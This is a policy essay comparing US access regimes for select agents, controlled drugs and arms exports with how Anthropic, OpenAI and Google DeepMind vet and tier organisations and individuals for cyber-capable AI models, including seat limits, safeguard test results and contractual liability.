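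Some of these companies make weapons only for American customers. Others may not be legally required to register. The department knows that some businesses insist on registration even from suppliers the law doesn't cover. Those businesses may see registration as a sign of quality, although the government registers companies mainly to keep track of them. If an AI developer published a list of registered institutions, people might also take being listed as a sign of quality.

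The base registration fee is $3,000 a year, compared with the $888 that a doctor pays the DEA for three years. A company that received 25 approvals in the past year would normally pay $26,000. These sums are trivial for a large arms manufacturer, but one small manufacturer told the department that the new fee would take 1% of its revenue. An AI developer that charged this much to register would exclude many freelance security researchers before checking them.

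### Who can be an empowered official?

Part 122 doesn't mention empowered officials, so the role becomes important when a registered company wants a licence. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) defines the role in section 120.67. Except at some foreign brokers, the official must be a US person, which includes citizens and permanent residents. She must also meet four conditions.

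The applicant or one of its subsidiaries must directly employ the empowered official in a position with authority over policy or management. This seems to rule out an outside lawyer who signs applications for several clients, and a junior clerk who signs whatever her manager gives her. But the definition sets no minimum rank, so a fairly junior compliance manager might qualify if the company gives her enough authority.

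The company must also authorise the empowered official in writing to sign applications on its behalf. If she signs a false application, the company can't easily claim that she lacked the authority to sign it.

An empowered official must understand the export rules and the criminal, civil and administrative penalties for breaking them. The definition of the role doesn't require an exam, a records check or State Department approval of the appointment. The Responsible Official at a select agent laboratory, by contrast, has to pass an FBI check.

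The last condition is independent authority. The official must be able to inquire into any aspect of a proposed export and verify that the deal is legal and the application is accurate. She must also be able to refuse to sign "without prejudice or other adverse recourse", which means that the company may not punish her for refusing, even if she hasn't proved that the deal is illegal.

### A drawing for a foreign supplier

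Suppose an engineer at an American company wants an Italian machine shop to make metal housings for a missile's guidance unit. The housings are on the munitions list. He asks the company's empowered official to sign an application to send the shop a drawing, which he describes as simple instructions for making the part.

She first checks whether exporting the drawing requires permission. It does, because the drawing is required to make an item on the list and therefore counts as technical data. A marketing brochure with a basic description of the missile would not need permission, and neither would a textbook explanation of how metal bends under load. If she couldn't tell whether a rule applied, the company could ask DDTC for an advisory opinion, though a favourable answer would not bind the department or permit the export.

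She then opens the file and finds that the drawing has a second page, which explains how the engineer calculated the thickness of the housing's walls. The rules distinguish between giving a foreign manufacturer what it needs to build a part and giving it the analysis behind the design. The machine shop doesn't need the calculations, and they could help somebody design a different missile. The engineer's description of the file is therefore wrong.

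She also asks who will see the drawing in Italy. The engineer says it will go only to the owner, but later admits he hasn't asked who operates the machines. If an operator is from a third country, showing that person technical data in Italy counts as another export, from Italy to the operator's country. The company may also need a different form of approval, because the State Department approves some foreign manufacturing through an agreement between the two companies, which covers more than a single shipment.

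So she refuses to sign. The engineer's manager complains that the company could lose a contract because of the delay, but the official can keep refusing until the engineer removes the calculations and finds out who will work on the housings. Even if she then signs, the State Department can reject the application. It can also revoke a licence later without prior notice, for example if it decides that national security requires it.

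The empowered official's judgement still matters when an exemption lets a company export without a licence. For certain exemptions that depend on written direction from the Defense Department, the *DoD Exemption Guidelines Summary* from the department's technology security agency (DTSA) limits the military's role to validating that the company's use fits that direction. It names the empowered official as the person responsible on the company's side.

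But the engineer could email the drawing to Italy without telling her. That would be an unlicensed export, and she might not learn of it for months. She can refuse to sign an application, but she can't stop people from sending files unless the company also controls who can open them.

### Who can see the drawing inside the company?

The ITAR does not require the government to vet each engineer by name. Under the State Department's definitions, sending technical data to a US person is not an export if both the sender and the recipient are in the United States. A company can therefore give a technical drawing to any US person on its staff in the country without a licence. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum.

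But showing the drawing to a foreign engineer in the same office is a "deemed export", even though nothing leaves the building. It counts as an export to every country where she has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. If she was a Brazilian citizen and later became a Canadian one, the company would be exporting the drawing to both countries. It would need a licence or other approval first, unless an exemption applied.

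US-person status is a crude measure of trustworthiness. A citizen with large gambling debts can see a controlled drawing without a records check, while a foreign colleague with twenty years of excellent service needs government permission. This makes some sense for rules meant to control what other countries learn about American weapons. It would be a poor way to choose users of a cyber-capable model, since an American criminal can attack a hospital as easily as a foreign criminal can.

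The company can be stricter with its own staff than the law requires. Many companies set these limits in a technology control plan, a document that says who may see which data and how the company will keep everyone else out. Our company might put the housing drawings in a folder that only the missile team can open, and keep foreign visitors out of the workshop. The US-person rule alone would let the company show the drawings to any employee who is a US person, including a receptionist.

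The plan also has to cover IT staff. If the drawings are encrypted, the company needs authorisation before it gives a foreign administrator a password that would let her open them, even if she only wants to fix the server. The select agent program has a similar rule for anyone who can open the freezer unsupervised. But a company can store unclassified drawings on servers in many foreign countries without this counting as an export, provided the encryption meets federal standards and no third party gets the means to decrypt them.

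These rules focus on who holds the key. A login to a hosted AI model works much like a key, because it gives someone access regardless of where the computers are. A developer could hold the bank responsible for every login it issues.

### How the role differs from the Responsible Official's

The empowered official oversees transactions, rather than the people and places that the RO oversees. The ITAR definition doesn't require her to be on site, inspect rooms or decide which engineers can open a folder, although a company may also give her those duties.

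The difference matters if an engineer copies every missile drawing onto a personal drive. He hasn't proposed an export, so the empowered official has no application to examine. An RO's duties would cover an approved scientist who misused her access to a freezer, though the RO might not notice either. On the other hand, the empowered official has to consider what a trustworthy colleague plans to do. The engineer in the earlier example was honest and entitled to see the drawing, but he was still about to send too much of it abroad.

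At the bank with forty analysts, somebody in the RO's position would decide who should have a seat and remove it when it was no longer needed, while somebody in the empowered official's position would check before each test whether the owner of the target system had agreed to it. The bank could easily do the first job well and neglect the second, and even a careful analyst could then attack the wrong company's server because nobody had checked the letter of permission.

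### Can an employee refuse her employer's business?

The empowered official's salary comes from the company whose deals she may have to block. The definition addresses this conflict more directly than the rule on ROs does, but it only describes the authority an official must have. It doesn't set a penalty for a company that punishes her or specify where she can complain.

A company could also put pressure on an empowered official without openly punishing her. The definition doesn't bar it from linking her bonus to export sales, or from appointing several empowered officials and taking an application that one has refused to another who is more likely to approve it. In a small machine shop, the owner may be the only person with enough authority for the role, and she would then have to refuse her own company's applications.

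The official and the company do have some reasons to be careful. She could face personal penalties for signing a false application, and the company could lose its licences. The State Department only has to believe that a party to the export has broken the rules to suspend or revoke a licence. The 2022 rule also describes these decisions as outside review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging federal agencies in court. Losing one contract usually does far less harm to a company that depends on exports than losing its licences.

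In an archived document, *Compliance Programs*, DDTC also said that a company's compliance policy should set out, among other details, the duties and authority of its empowered officials. On an archived web page, DDTC "strongly advises" registrants to have compliance programmes, which suggests that it saw them as good practice rather than a general legal duty.

DDTC's new guidelines of December 2022 explain how companies and universities should design and run a compliance programme (WorldECR, *DDTC publishes new ICP guidelines*, 2022). DDTC calls the 63-page document a foundation and does not claim that it is exhaustive (Clifford Chance, *ITAR Compliance Programs*, 2022). The guidelines describe management's commitment as "one of the most important factors" in a culture of compliance (quoted in Mohawk Global, *New ITAR Guidelines Issued by the DDTC*).

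A summary in Mondaq's *Hot or at Least Warm off the Press* describes this commitment as including a compliance function with empowered officials, trained employees and the support of top management. It adds that the guidelines could help a company get more lenient treatment when it reports its own violations. This gives companies a reason to support the official before anything goes wrong, although her manager may still not welcome a refusal.

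The guidance shows what DDTC wants companies to do, but it's weak evidence that the protection works. To judge that, we would need to know how often officials refuse to sign and what happens to their pay and careers afterwards. Licensing figures don't include refusals, because an application that nobody signs never reaches the State Department, so a company whose official stops ten bad deals a year could look the same in those figures as one that never proposes any.

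The department also depends partly on companies and universities to report their own failures. DDTC's *ITAR Compliance* (2022), a presentation for universities, lists voluntary disclosures and self-identified weaknesses among the ways universities contribute to enforcement. An institution that ignores its empowered official is probably also less likely to report that it did so.

An AI developer could fix part of this problem by asking the bank's official to send it a short note whenever she refuses a test. The developer would then know whether she ever refuses anything, and it could ask questions if the bank replaced her soon after a refusal. But the bank might start settling disagreements informally, before she made a refusal she would have to report.

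## How do AI developers now decide who gets cyber access?

Anthropic and OpenAI approve both organisations and individuals for defensive security work, but only organisations can apply for the tiers that allow realistic attacks. Google approves only organisations. At all three companies, an approved organisation chooses which of its staff get access.

These are company rules rather than laws, so the developers can change them quickly. They have done so several times since April 2026, and Anthropic has more changes due on 15 December.

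### From partner lists to tiers

Anthropic first gave access to partners it chose. In April 2026, eleven companies and foundations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, got Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In June Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations, across more than 15 countries, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026).

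A separate verification programme relaxed the safeguards on Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models for security professionals who applied. On 6 October Anthropic merged the two programmes into the Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. Although that figure comes from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners, it suggests that a developer can do a lot for defence by approving a couple of hundred large organisations. This does little for volunteers and small firms outside those organisations.

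OpenAI moved in the same direction. In May it launched its Daybreak security project with three levels of access to GPT-5.5, as True Tech's *OpenAI launches AI-powered Daybreak cyber defense platform* describes. Its approval scheme was then called Trusted Access for Cyber. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that AI companies were helping to decide which defenders could use the most advanced tools. OpenAI announced the present tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in August.

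### Anthropic's three tiers

The tiers differ in the work they allow, who may apply and how many people can use each approval.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations; an individual's approval covers one person |
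| Red Team Access | Penetration tests and exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems | Organisations | Up to 25 |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a paid Claude plan and a government photo ID, describes her security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that open-source maintainers may qualify, as may researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The process is lighter than a security clearance, but it does check each applicant's identity.

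An organisation sends Anthropic one application through an owner or administrator of its account. It gives its legal name, address and business registration number, and the person applying must be ready to verify their identity. Approval covers only that account, much as a select agent certificate covers only one location.

For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants evidence that the applicant's real work is testing systems by attacking them. Suppose some of the bank's forty analysts form a red team, which attacks the bank's own systems to find weaknesses. The bank must show that it has a serious security programme, for example with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. It names the team and its leader and gives the team's approximate size. It also needs some evidence of the team's skill, such as professional testing certificates, conference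 talks or a redacted report of an earlier test.

Anthropic also requires the bank to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This resembles the way the empowered official checks a deal before it goes ahead, but Anthropic doesn't ask to see each approval.

A specialist testing firm may need to show only one recent credit, in its own name, for finding a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. A smaller firm with no such credit or accreditation can instead show that it registered as a business at least a year ago, advertises testing services, has two certified testers and has done recent client work. Providing this evidence doesn't guarantee approval.

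Under these rules, the difference between an organisation and an individual can be small. A bug hunter with fifty credits can't apply for Red Team Access as an individual. But if she and a friend had set up a company a year ago and both held testing certificates, they might qualify after one job for a client. The company would also have to attest that it had certain security controls, including background checks and devices it controls. A lone researcher would find some of these controls awkward to apply to herself, which may be why Anthropic prefers organisations for this work.

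Reviews for Red Team Access should take two weeks but were taking longer in early December because of high demand. An organisation that qualifies for Defense Access gets that access while it waits for the Red Team review.

### How an administrator fills the seats

Approval alone doesn't give the bank's analysts access on most of Anthropic's products. If the bank uses Claude Console, where customers connect their own software to the models, an administrator puts the chosen users in a separate workspace and turns on Defense Access there. On an Enterprise plan, the administrator assigns it to a role. On the smaller Team plan, it applies to every user.

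Anthropic advises customers to give each group only the tier it needs. The bank might give six testers Red Team seats and the other thirty-four analysts Defense Access. For the two higher tiers, Anthropic limits access to the team the bank named in its application, but the bank chooses which team members to add and doesn't have to apply again for each one.

In Claude Console, each of an organisation's administrators takes up one of the 75 or 25 seats, even if she never runs a test. This makes sense because she could give herself access. If the bank goes over its limit, even by one person, all of its workspaces lose access until it removes the extra people.

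### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and checking that patches work. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled research into new flaws. Both require approval, and users may test only systems they own or have permission to test.

An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and verify her identity. She must also turn on OpenAI's Advanced Account Security setting and sign in with a hardware security key, a small physical device. The credential on the key must be impossible to copy to another device, so a passkey saved on her phone doesn't count. The DEA's requirements for signing electronic prescriptions are similar, though the DEA also accepts a password combined with a fingerprint. OpenAI moved the deadline for existing users to get a key from 1 September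 2026 to 1 October.

Organisations go through a different process. Any user can start the application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. A company called Persona then emails the contact named on the form to verify the organisation through a "Know Your Business" check. OpenAI next runs its own checks and decides whether the organisation qualifies for Blue, Red or both, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

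After approval, access stays off until an owner turns it on. For people who sign in through ChatGPT, a workspace owner does this for particular roles. For software that connects directly to the models, an owner of the organisation's account does it for particular projects. In the Codex app, OpenAI's coding tool, users who sign in through ChatGPT must also switch Daybreak on before making a request. An analyst with a Blue or Red seat can therefore do ordinary work under the standard safeguards.

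The controls for individual projects improve on the earlier rules. In June, OpenAI said that customers should reserve the approved organisation or workspace entirely for internal security work, so a software company that also used OpenAI's models to serve its own customers had to keep the two uses apart. Such a company can now use one internal project for Daybreak without opening a second account.

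### Can an individual get Daybreak Red?

Individuals can't currently apply for Red. OpenAI offers it only to approved business and enterprise organisations. It says some individuals may have access as an exception, but doesn't say how they got it.

The rule seems to have become stricter over the autumn. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* quotes OpenAI in August as saying that both tiers were available to approved individuals and organisations. Some of the exceptions may be people OpenAI approved then.

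Red approval doesn't give customers access to every model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers in November, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reported that all approved Red customers would get it over the following weeks. At the end of November, OpenAI still required separate approval for the model. It also required Red organisations to use single sign-on, which lets an employer control its staff's logins in one place.

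An employer's approval can also change a Blue user's access. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but most Blue users still face the standard safeguards on the flagship GPT-6 Astra. Astra can refuse fewer of a Blue user's requests if her workspace or organisation has Red approval. Two equally qualified analysts with Blue access could therefore get different answers from Astra to the same request because they work for different employers.

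Anthropic's Defense Access covers its strongest Mythos models, including for individuals, but limits the tasks the models will do. An independent researcher can therefore use Anthropic's best models for approved defensive work, whereas OpenAI reduces refusals for her only on models below its most capable ones.

### The verification error

By August 2026, OpenAI had found a technical fault in its process for verifying individuals and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised and told those users to reapply under its current requirements, without guaranteeing that they would regain access.

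OpenAI did not say in its notice how many accounts were affected or what the fault was. The fault had probably let some people through without a complete check, since OpenAI withdrew access rather than granting it. But some of those who lost access may have been entitled to it, and they would have had to prove this again because of someone else's mistake.

The fault affected only individual accounts. This is weak evidence that checking organisations is safer, because a mistake in checking the bank could give forty unsuitable people access at once. The episode does show that a developer can withdraw credentials quickly when it finds an error, whereas recovering a pathogen that someone has already taken home is much harder.

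### Google approves only organisations

In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and fixing flaws, and limited access to governments and trusted partners. Google had not yet published its selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

Google set out more of its rules when it launched the Fairwind Program in September. The program gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms. Flynn (2026) put the number of partners at more than 650 in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Applicants contact their Google Cloud account team, and Google checks each organisation's security history and record of ethical operations.

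Partners may give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams. They must make each user sign in separately and track what employees do with the model. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes no route for individuals. The scheme is the closest of the three to pure institutional registration, and it leaves out the freelance bug hunters whom Anthropic and OpenAI admit at their lower tiers.

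### The five jobs in the three schemes

Each developer checks organisations and lets them choose their own users. Anthropic and OpenAI also credential individuals who apply on their own.

| Job | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies? | An organisation's owner or administrator; individuals for Defense Access | An organisation's administrator; individuals for Blue | The organisation |
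| Whom does the developer check? | The organisation and the person applying for it; each individual applicant | The organisation; each individual applicant | The organisation |
| Who decides on each user? | The organisation's administrator; Anthropic for individuals | The organisation's owners; OpenAI for individuals | The organisation, within its security teams |
| Who bears the punishment for misuse? | The approved organisation or individual, who can lose access | The approved organisation or individual, who must stay within the approved scope | The organisation, under terms it has accepted |
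| Who reports changes? | The administrator updates the seats | The owners update roles and projects | The organisation tracks its employees' access |

The select agent program also lets the institution choose who needs access, but the government then checks every person by name. None of the three developers describes such a check for an organisation's ordinary users. In this respect their schemes are more like the hospital that lets a resident prescribe under its DEA number, but they have no equivalent of the licensing that doctors go through first.

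### How much do the lower tiers unlock?

Letting individuals into the lower tiers carries less risk than it might seem, because those tiers release very little attacking ability.

Anthropic tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model must plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model made five attempts at each challenge under each set of safeguards. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

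ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the model's success rate with no safeguards was 67.6%, about the same as the 68% under Red Team Access. So on this test, the important step is from Defense to Red Team. Specialized Access appears to matter mainly for certain dangerous targets and techniques, not for general attacking ability.

OpenAI's figures show an even sharper jump. *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* (Shivam, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% of advanced attack requests through Blue, barely more than under standard safeguards, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95%.

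Both sets of results come from the developers' own tests of attack work, so they don't measure how useful the lower tiers are to malware analysts. Four successes in 50 attempts still leaves some risk, since a determined attacker would try more than 50 times. But the results do show that individuals get little of the models' dangerous capabilities, because the tiers that release most of them are for organisations.

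The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that security researchers feel Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The complaint seems fair for a freelance penetration tester, whose ordinary work the limits exclude. It is weaker for someone who mostly fixes code, since both companies' general models already help with that.

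Cost is probably a smaller obstacle than under the ITAR. In July Anthropic described its verification programme as free, though users now need a paid plan or account. OpenAI invites non-profits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure to apply for subsidised use of Daybreak, but its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says expressing interest doesn't guarantee access to a model.

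### Giving customers the results without a seat

A developer can also give people the benefit of a restricted model without letting them instruct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model. A user who can receive only a patch or a security alert has far less opportunity to steer the model towards an attack. Somewhat similarly, a patient can take a prescribed opioid without a DEA number because the prescriber, who chose the drug and the dose, has one.

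A security firm with access to Anthropic's programme needs separate approval to use the model for clients. Its own staff must run the model and review the work before a client sees it. Since October, Anthropic has also accepted applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, but it doesn't yet accept them for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to pass their access on to clients and has a separate partner programme for companies that want to build services.

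This could serve many small organisations that would never pass a Red Team review. A village hospital, for example, needs its security flaws fixed but has little reason to write exploits itself. It wouldn't help freelance penetration testers, whose job is to decide what to attack next.

### The government's part in admission

The US government helps review every new applicant for Anthropic's Specialized Access. Each applicant organisation must show that it has permission to test critical systems and explain what work it can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid isn't enough, because most defensive work on a grid doesn't require this tier. Anthropic sets no target time for these reviews.

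Members of Project Glasswing moved into the tier without needing new approval for the models they already used. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad. A foreign grid operator that wants to join the tier therefore has to pass a review that involves the US government.

Anthropic doesn't say which agency takes part, what records it searches or whether it can veto an applicant. The select agent program's rules, by contrast, list the grounds for refusing a person, and anyone refused can appeal. Anthropic's secrecy may be sensible if the government relies on intelligence about an applicant, but it leaves a refused organisation with little idea what to fix.

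Anthropic has published some general reasons for refusing organisations at any tier. These include the risk that somebody could divert the capabilities and the risk that the organisation's government could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, although government red teams can apply for Red Team Access themselves.

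OpenAI has a separate application route for governments. The first question on its form for organisations, *Request Daybreak Access*, is whether the applicant is a government entity or needs access for work on a government's behalf. OpenAI describes the Daybreak review as its own and mentions no joint review with the US government. In June, however, it let the Trump administration decide which customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol, so its published process may not determine who gets a future model.

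An organisation that Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence. An individual who fails OpenAI's identity check may get another attempt, but support staff can't overturn the result or tell them what the checks found.

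## Who is answerable when access is misused?

A bank analyst with approved access could use it to break into a competitor's network. The gatekeeper might then punish the analyst, the bank that gave her access, or the manager who was supposed to supervise her. The three government regimes can act against both an institution and an individual over the same incident. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly hold their customer responsible, which is the bank if it applied for access or the analyst if she applied on her own.

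| Scheme | Institution | Named official | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select agents | Can lose its registration and face civil penalties | Must ensure compliance, and can lose the approval her job requires | Can lose approval and face prosecution |
| DEA | A hospital or pharmacy can lose its registration | Hospitals need not name one to issue prescribing codes | A doctor can lose her registration, and a resident her hospital code |
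| ITAR | Can lose its licences | Can face penalties for signing a false application | Can face penalties for exporting without permission |
| AI developers | Can lose access and owe compensation | No personal penalty in the general terms | Can lose access |

### What happens to a laboratory that breaks the rules?

A laboratory that breaks the select agent rules doesn't necessarily lose its registration. If the problems are serious and keep recurring but pose no imminent danger, it can volunteer for a corrective action plan that says how and when it will fix each one. The Federal Select Agent Program then monitors the laboratory closely. The program can also suspend all or part of a registration, or revoke it. It can refer the laboratory to another federal office for investigation and a possible fine, and it reports apparent crimes to the FBI.

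The program rarely used its heavier sanctions in 2024. It did not suspend or revoke any registrations, referred one laboratory for investigation, and accepted one new laboratory into a corrective action plan. Yet inspectors found signs of a possible crime in 14 matters, which the program reported to the FBI. These reports may not have led to any convictions.

Closing a laboratory may hurt the public as well as its staff, since state and local governments may rely on their own laboratories to identify dangerous pathogens. Officials therefore have good reasons to prefer a plan to a revocation, and the people who run laboratories presumably know this.

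An AI developer would face the same difficulty with a power company that uses a cyber-capable model to find flaws in its own network. If the company lost access, the network might become less safe. A partial suspension would often be better. For example, the developer could stop the company from using the model for penetration tests but let its other staff keep using it to analyse malicious software.

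### Is the official liable for what other people do?

If a Responsible Official knows that a student lacks approval and lets him keep his key to the pathogen freezer, both of them have broken the rules. Her position is less clear if an approved scientist secretly takes a culture home. Section 73.9, which creates her job, doesn't make her automatically liable for everything her colleagues do. But it requires her to ensure compliance, so investigators would probably ask whether she had missed any warnings.

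An empowered official's personal risk is easier to identify because she signs documents. She is answerable for signing an application she knows is false, but the definition of her role doesn't make her liable if an engineer emails a drawing abroad without telling her.

Tying liability to a signature is fair, but it gives the official a reason not to look too closely, since she is safer if she never learns about the engineer's plans. The RO's wider duty discourages this deliberate ignorance because the RO is supposed to find out what happens in the laboratory. However, the RO may then have to answer for problems that she had little chance of finding.

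Having an official in either role doesn't clear the institution of responsibility. A university can't keep its registration by blaming its responsible official, nor can an arms exporter keep its licences just by firing the person who signed. If they could, institutions could escape penalties by appointing someone to take the blame.

### Two people behind one prescription

The DEA's rules make two people, usually with different employers, answerable for the same prescription. The doctor is responsible for prescribing properly, and the pharmacist who fills the prescription has a "corresponding responsibility." The pharmacist doesn't have to re-examine the patient. But if a doctor two hundred miles away has sent thirty identical oxycodone prescriptions in one morning, the pharmacist can't justify filling them by saying that the doctor's DEA number was valid.

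This arrangement is useful because the pharmacist sees things that a registration check misses. The DEA may have approved the doctor three years ago, but the pharmacist sees what she prescribed today. He also has a reason to refuse a suspicious prescription, even though he would make money by filling it.

The developer of a hosted AI model is in a position much like the pharmacist's, because it receives every request and can refuse any of them. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer whose model had helped with an obviously criminal request couldn't defend itself by pointing to a customer's approval. It would be harder to decide what counts as obvious, since the developer often can't tell whether a user has permission.

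The developers' contracts put most of the responsibility for misuse on the customer. This is normal for a business contract, which the seller writes largely to protect itself. But it gives developers less reason to catch misuse than if they were responsible themselves, although they also have reputations to protect.

### What OpenAI's customers accepted in August

In August 2026, OpenAI required organisations applying to its cyber programme to accept an addendum to their ordinary contract. The addendum made the customer "responsible for all activities" carried out with its approved credentials, which included the organisation's ID, the user IDs OpenAI had approved and the API keys (codes that let a customer's software connect to a model).

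The clause made no exception for stolen keys or for misuse that the customer didn't know about. A bank whose analyst attacked a competitor would have been answerable to OpenAI even if it had supervised her well. The bank could give access only to staff with a valid need, and it had to tell OpenAI immediately if it reasonably suspected that somebody was using the access without permission or for an unapproved purpose.

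The customer also had to indemnify OpenAI, including for reasonable legal fees, if somebody used the credentials in breach of the addendum and a third party then made OpenAI pay. The only exception was for government bodies that were legally barred from agreeing to this. A city's security team might therefore have been cheaper to insure than a bank's, but OpenAI would have been less likely to recover its losses from the city.

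Finally, the addendum removed the limits on the customer's liability. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's ordinary services agreement capped each side's total liability at the amount the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. That cap already excluded indemnities, so removing it for the customer changed less than it might seem.

If a bank paid OpenAI $500,000 a year and a competitor won $10 million from OpenAI because of the analyst's attack, the bank would owe the full $10 million under either document. If the bank's breach instead caused OpenAI $2 million in direct losses, the ordinary agreement would normally limit OpenAI's claim to $500,000, while the addendum would allow it to claim the full $2 million. The ordinary cap did not protect a customer that had been grossly negligent or had deliberately done wrong.

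The company warranted that the information in the application was true "in all respects". The employee who submitted it confirmed only that the information was accurate to the best of her knowledge, after proper inquiry and reasonable care. She also confirmed that she had authority to sign, and promised to tell OpenAI at once if she learned that the information was wrong or out of date. OpenAI then checked her government ID.

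So if the head of IT had lied to her about the bank's security, she would have kept her promise and the bank would have broken its own. This division of responsibility seems sensible, because the employee has to make a real effort to find out the truth but doesn't have to guarantee what every colleague tells her. The addendum set no personal penalty for her, though lying could still have got her into trouble with her employer or the law.

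It isn't clear whether new customers still accept these terms. OpenAI has since renamed the programme, and by late November the opening page of its application form no longer displayed an addendum, though applicants may see one at a later step. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November, contain no separate liability clause for Daybreak.

In November, OpenAI still held Daybreak users to some of the August duties. They were responsible for staying within their approved scope, had to agree to OpenAI's policy against cyber abuse and were forbidden to sell access to others. The public help pages don't make clear whether customers' liability has a limit, so customers would need to check the contract they signed.

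### How do Anthropic's terms compare?

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* set much the same general rule. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account and must defend Anthropic against claims arising from use that breaches Anthropic's usage policy. The customer's liability under this indemnity is unlimited. The terms cap other kinds of liability at twelve months' fees and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits.

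Anthropic's indemnity also has an exception that OpenAI's August addendum didn't spell out. The customer doesn't have to pay to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's fraud, deliberate misconduct, breach of the agreement or violation of the law. If the victim of an attack showed that Anthropic had broken the law by ignoring clear warnings about the analyst, the bank could argue that Anthropic should bear part of the cost.

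The duty to report is narrower. A customer must promptly tell Anthropic if it believes somebody has compromised its account or is attacking it in a way that could harm the service. An analyst who misuses her own login hasn't obviously compromised the account, so the bank might decide it had nothing to report. OpenAI's August wording left much less room for that conclusion because it expressly covered use for an unapproved purpose.

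Other terms could impose a stricter duty to report than these general terms do. Customers accept separate terms when they apply to the Cyber Verification Program, and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow it to attach extra conditions to models it designates.

Both companies can also respond without seeking money. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a customer's programme access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Narrowing could presumably mean moving a bank from Red Team Access down to Defense Access, so its security team could continue defensive work.

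Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, if one user broke the rules, OpenAI could first ask the customer to suspend that user's account, then suspend it itself if the customer was slow to act. OpenAI could also suspend the customer, but promised reasonable efforts to keep any emergency suspension narrow. The August addendum gave OpenAI wider discretion to take any action it considered necessary to protect the safety, security and integrity of its services or its business, including ending the customer's cyber access without a refund.

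Neither company describes anyone quite like an RO. When a customer wants to use a model in products or services for its own clients, Anthropic asks for the name and title of a company officer who signs off. OpenAI tells organisations to name the person who will run their first piece of work and the person who will review it. Both steps make it easier to find out later who made a decision, but neither company attaches a personal penalty to these roles.

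An independent researcher has nobody to share responsibility with. Anthropic's consumer terms make her responsible for all activity under her account. She might therefore have to answer for what a thief does with her login, so secure sign-in matters much more to her than to an ordinary Claude user.

### What can't a contract do?

A contract can move the cost of an attack from the developer to its customer, but it does little for the victim. If a bank's analyst uses OpenAI's model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital probably can't demand payment under the bank's contract with OpenAI, because it isn't a party to that contract. The bank's promise to indemnify OpenAI matters only if somebody brings a claim against OpenAI, so it makes no difference if the hospital sues the bank directly.

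Even when a customer's liability is unlimited, a developer can recover no more than the customer's assets and insurance. The threat of a $10 million claim might persuade a bank to supervise its analysts better. It would also frighten a two-person testing firm with $40,000 in its account, but OpenAI would recover very little from that firm. A dishonest firm could plan to go bankrupt rather than pay. A developer that relied on contracts alone would therefore be best protected against large customers, which also have the most to lose from a scandal.

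A developer can remove a customer from its own service, but not from anyone else's. When the DEA revokes a doctor's registration, she loses her federal authority to prescribe controlled drugs anywhere in the country. When OpenAI removes a testing firm, the firm can still apply to Anthropic, which may never learn why it left. OpenAI's 2025 agreement allowed it to share information about abuse after a suspension or termination where reasonably necessary to protect its services or third parties. OpenAI could therefore warn another developer in some cases, but didn't have to.

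A contract also gives the developer only limited powers to investigate. Anthropic generally retains data from everyone in its programme to look for misuse, and its terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information. But it can't search the analyst's home or force her manager to testify. If the bank says it has deleted its internal messages, Anthropic can end the contract but may never learn who gave the order.

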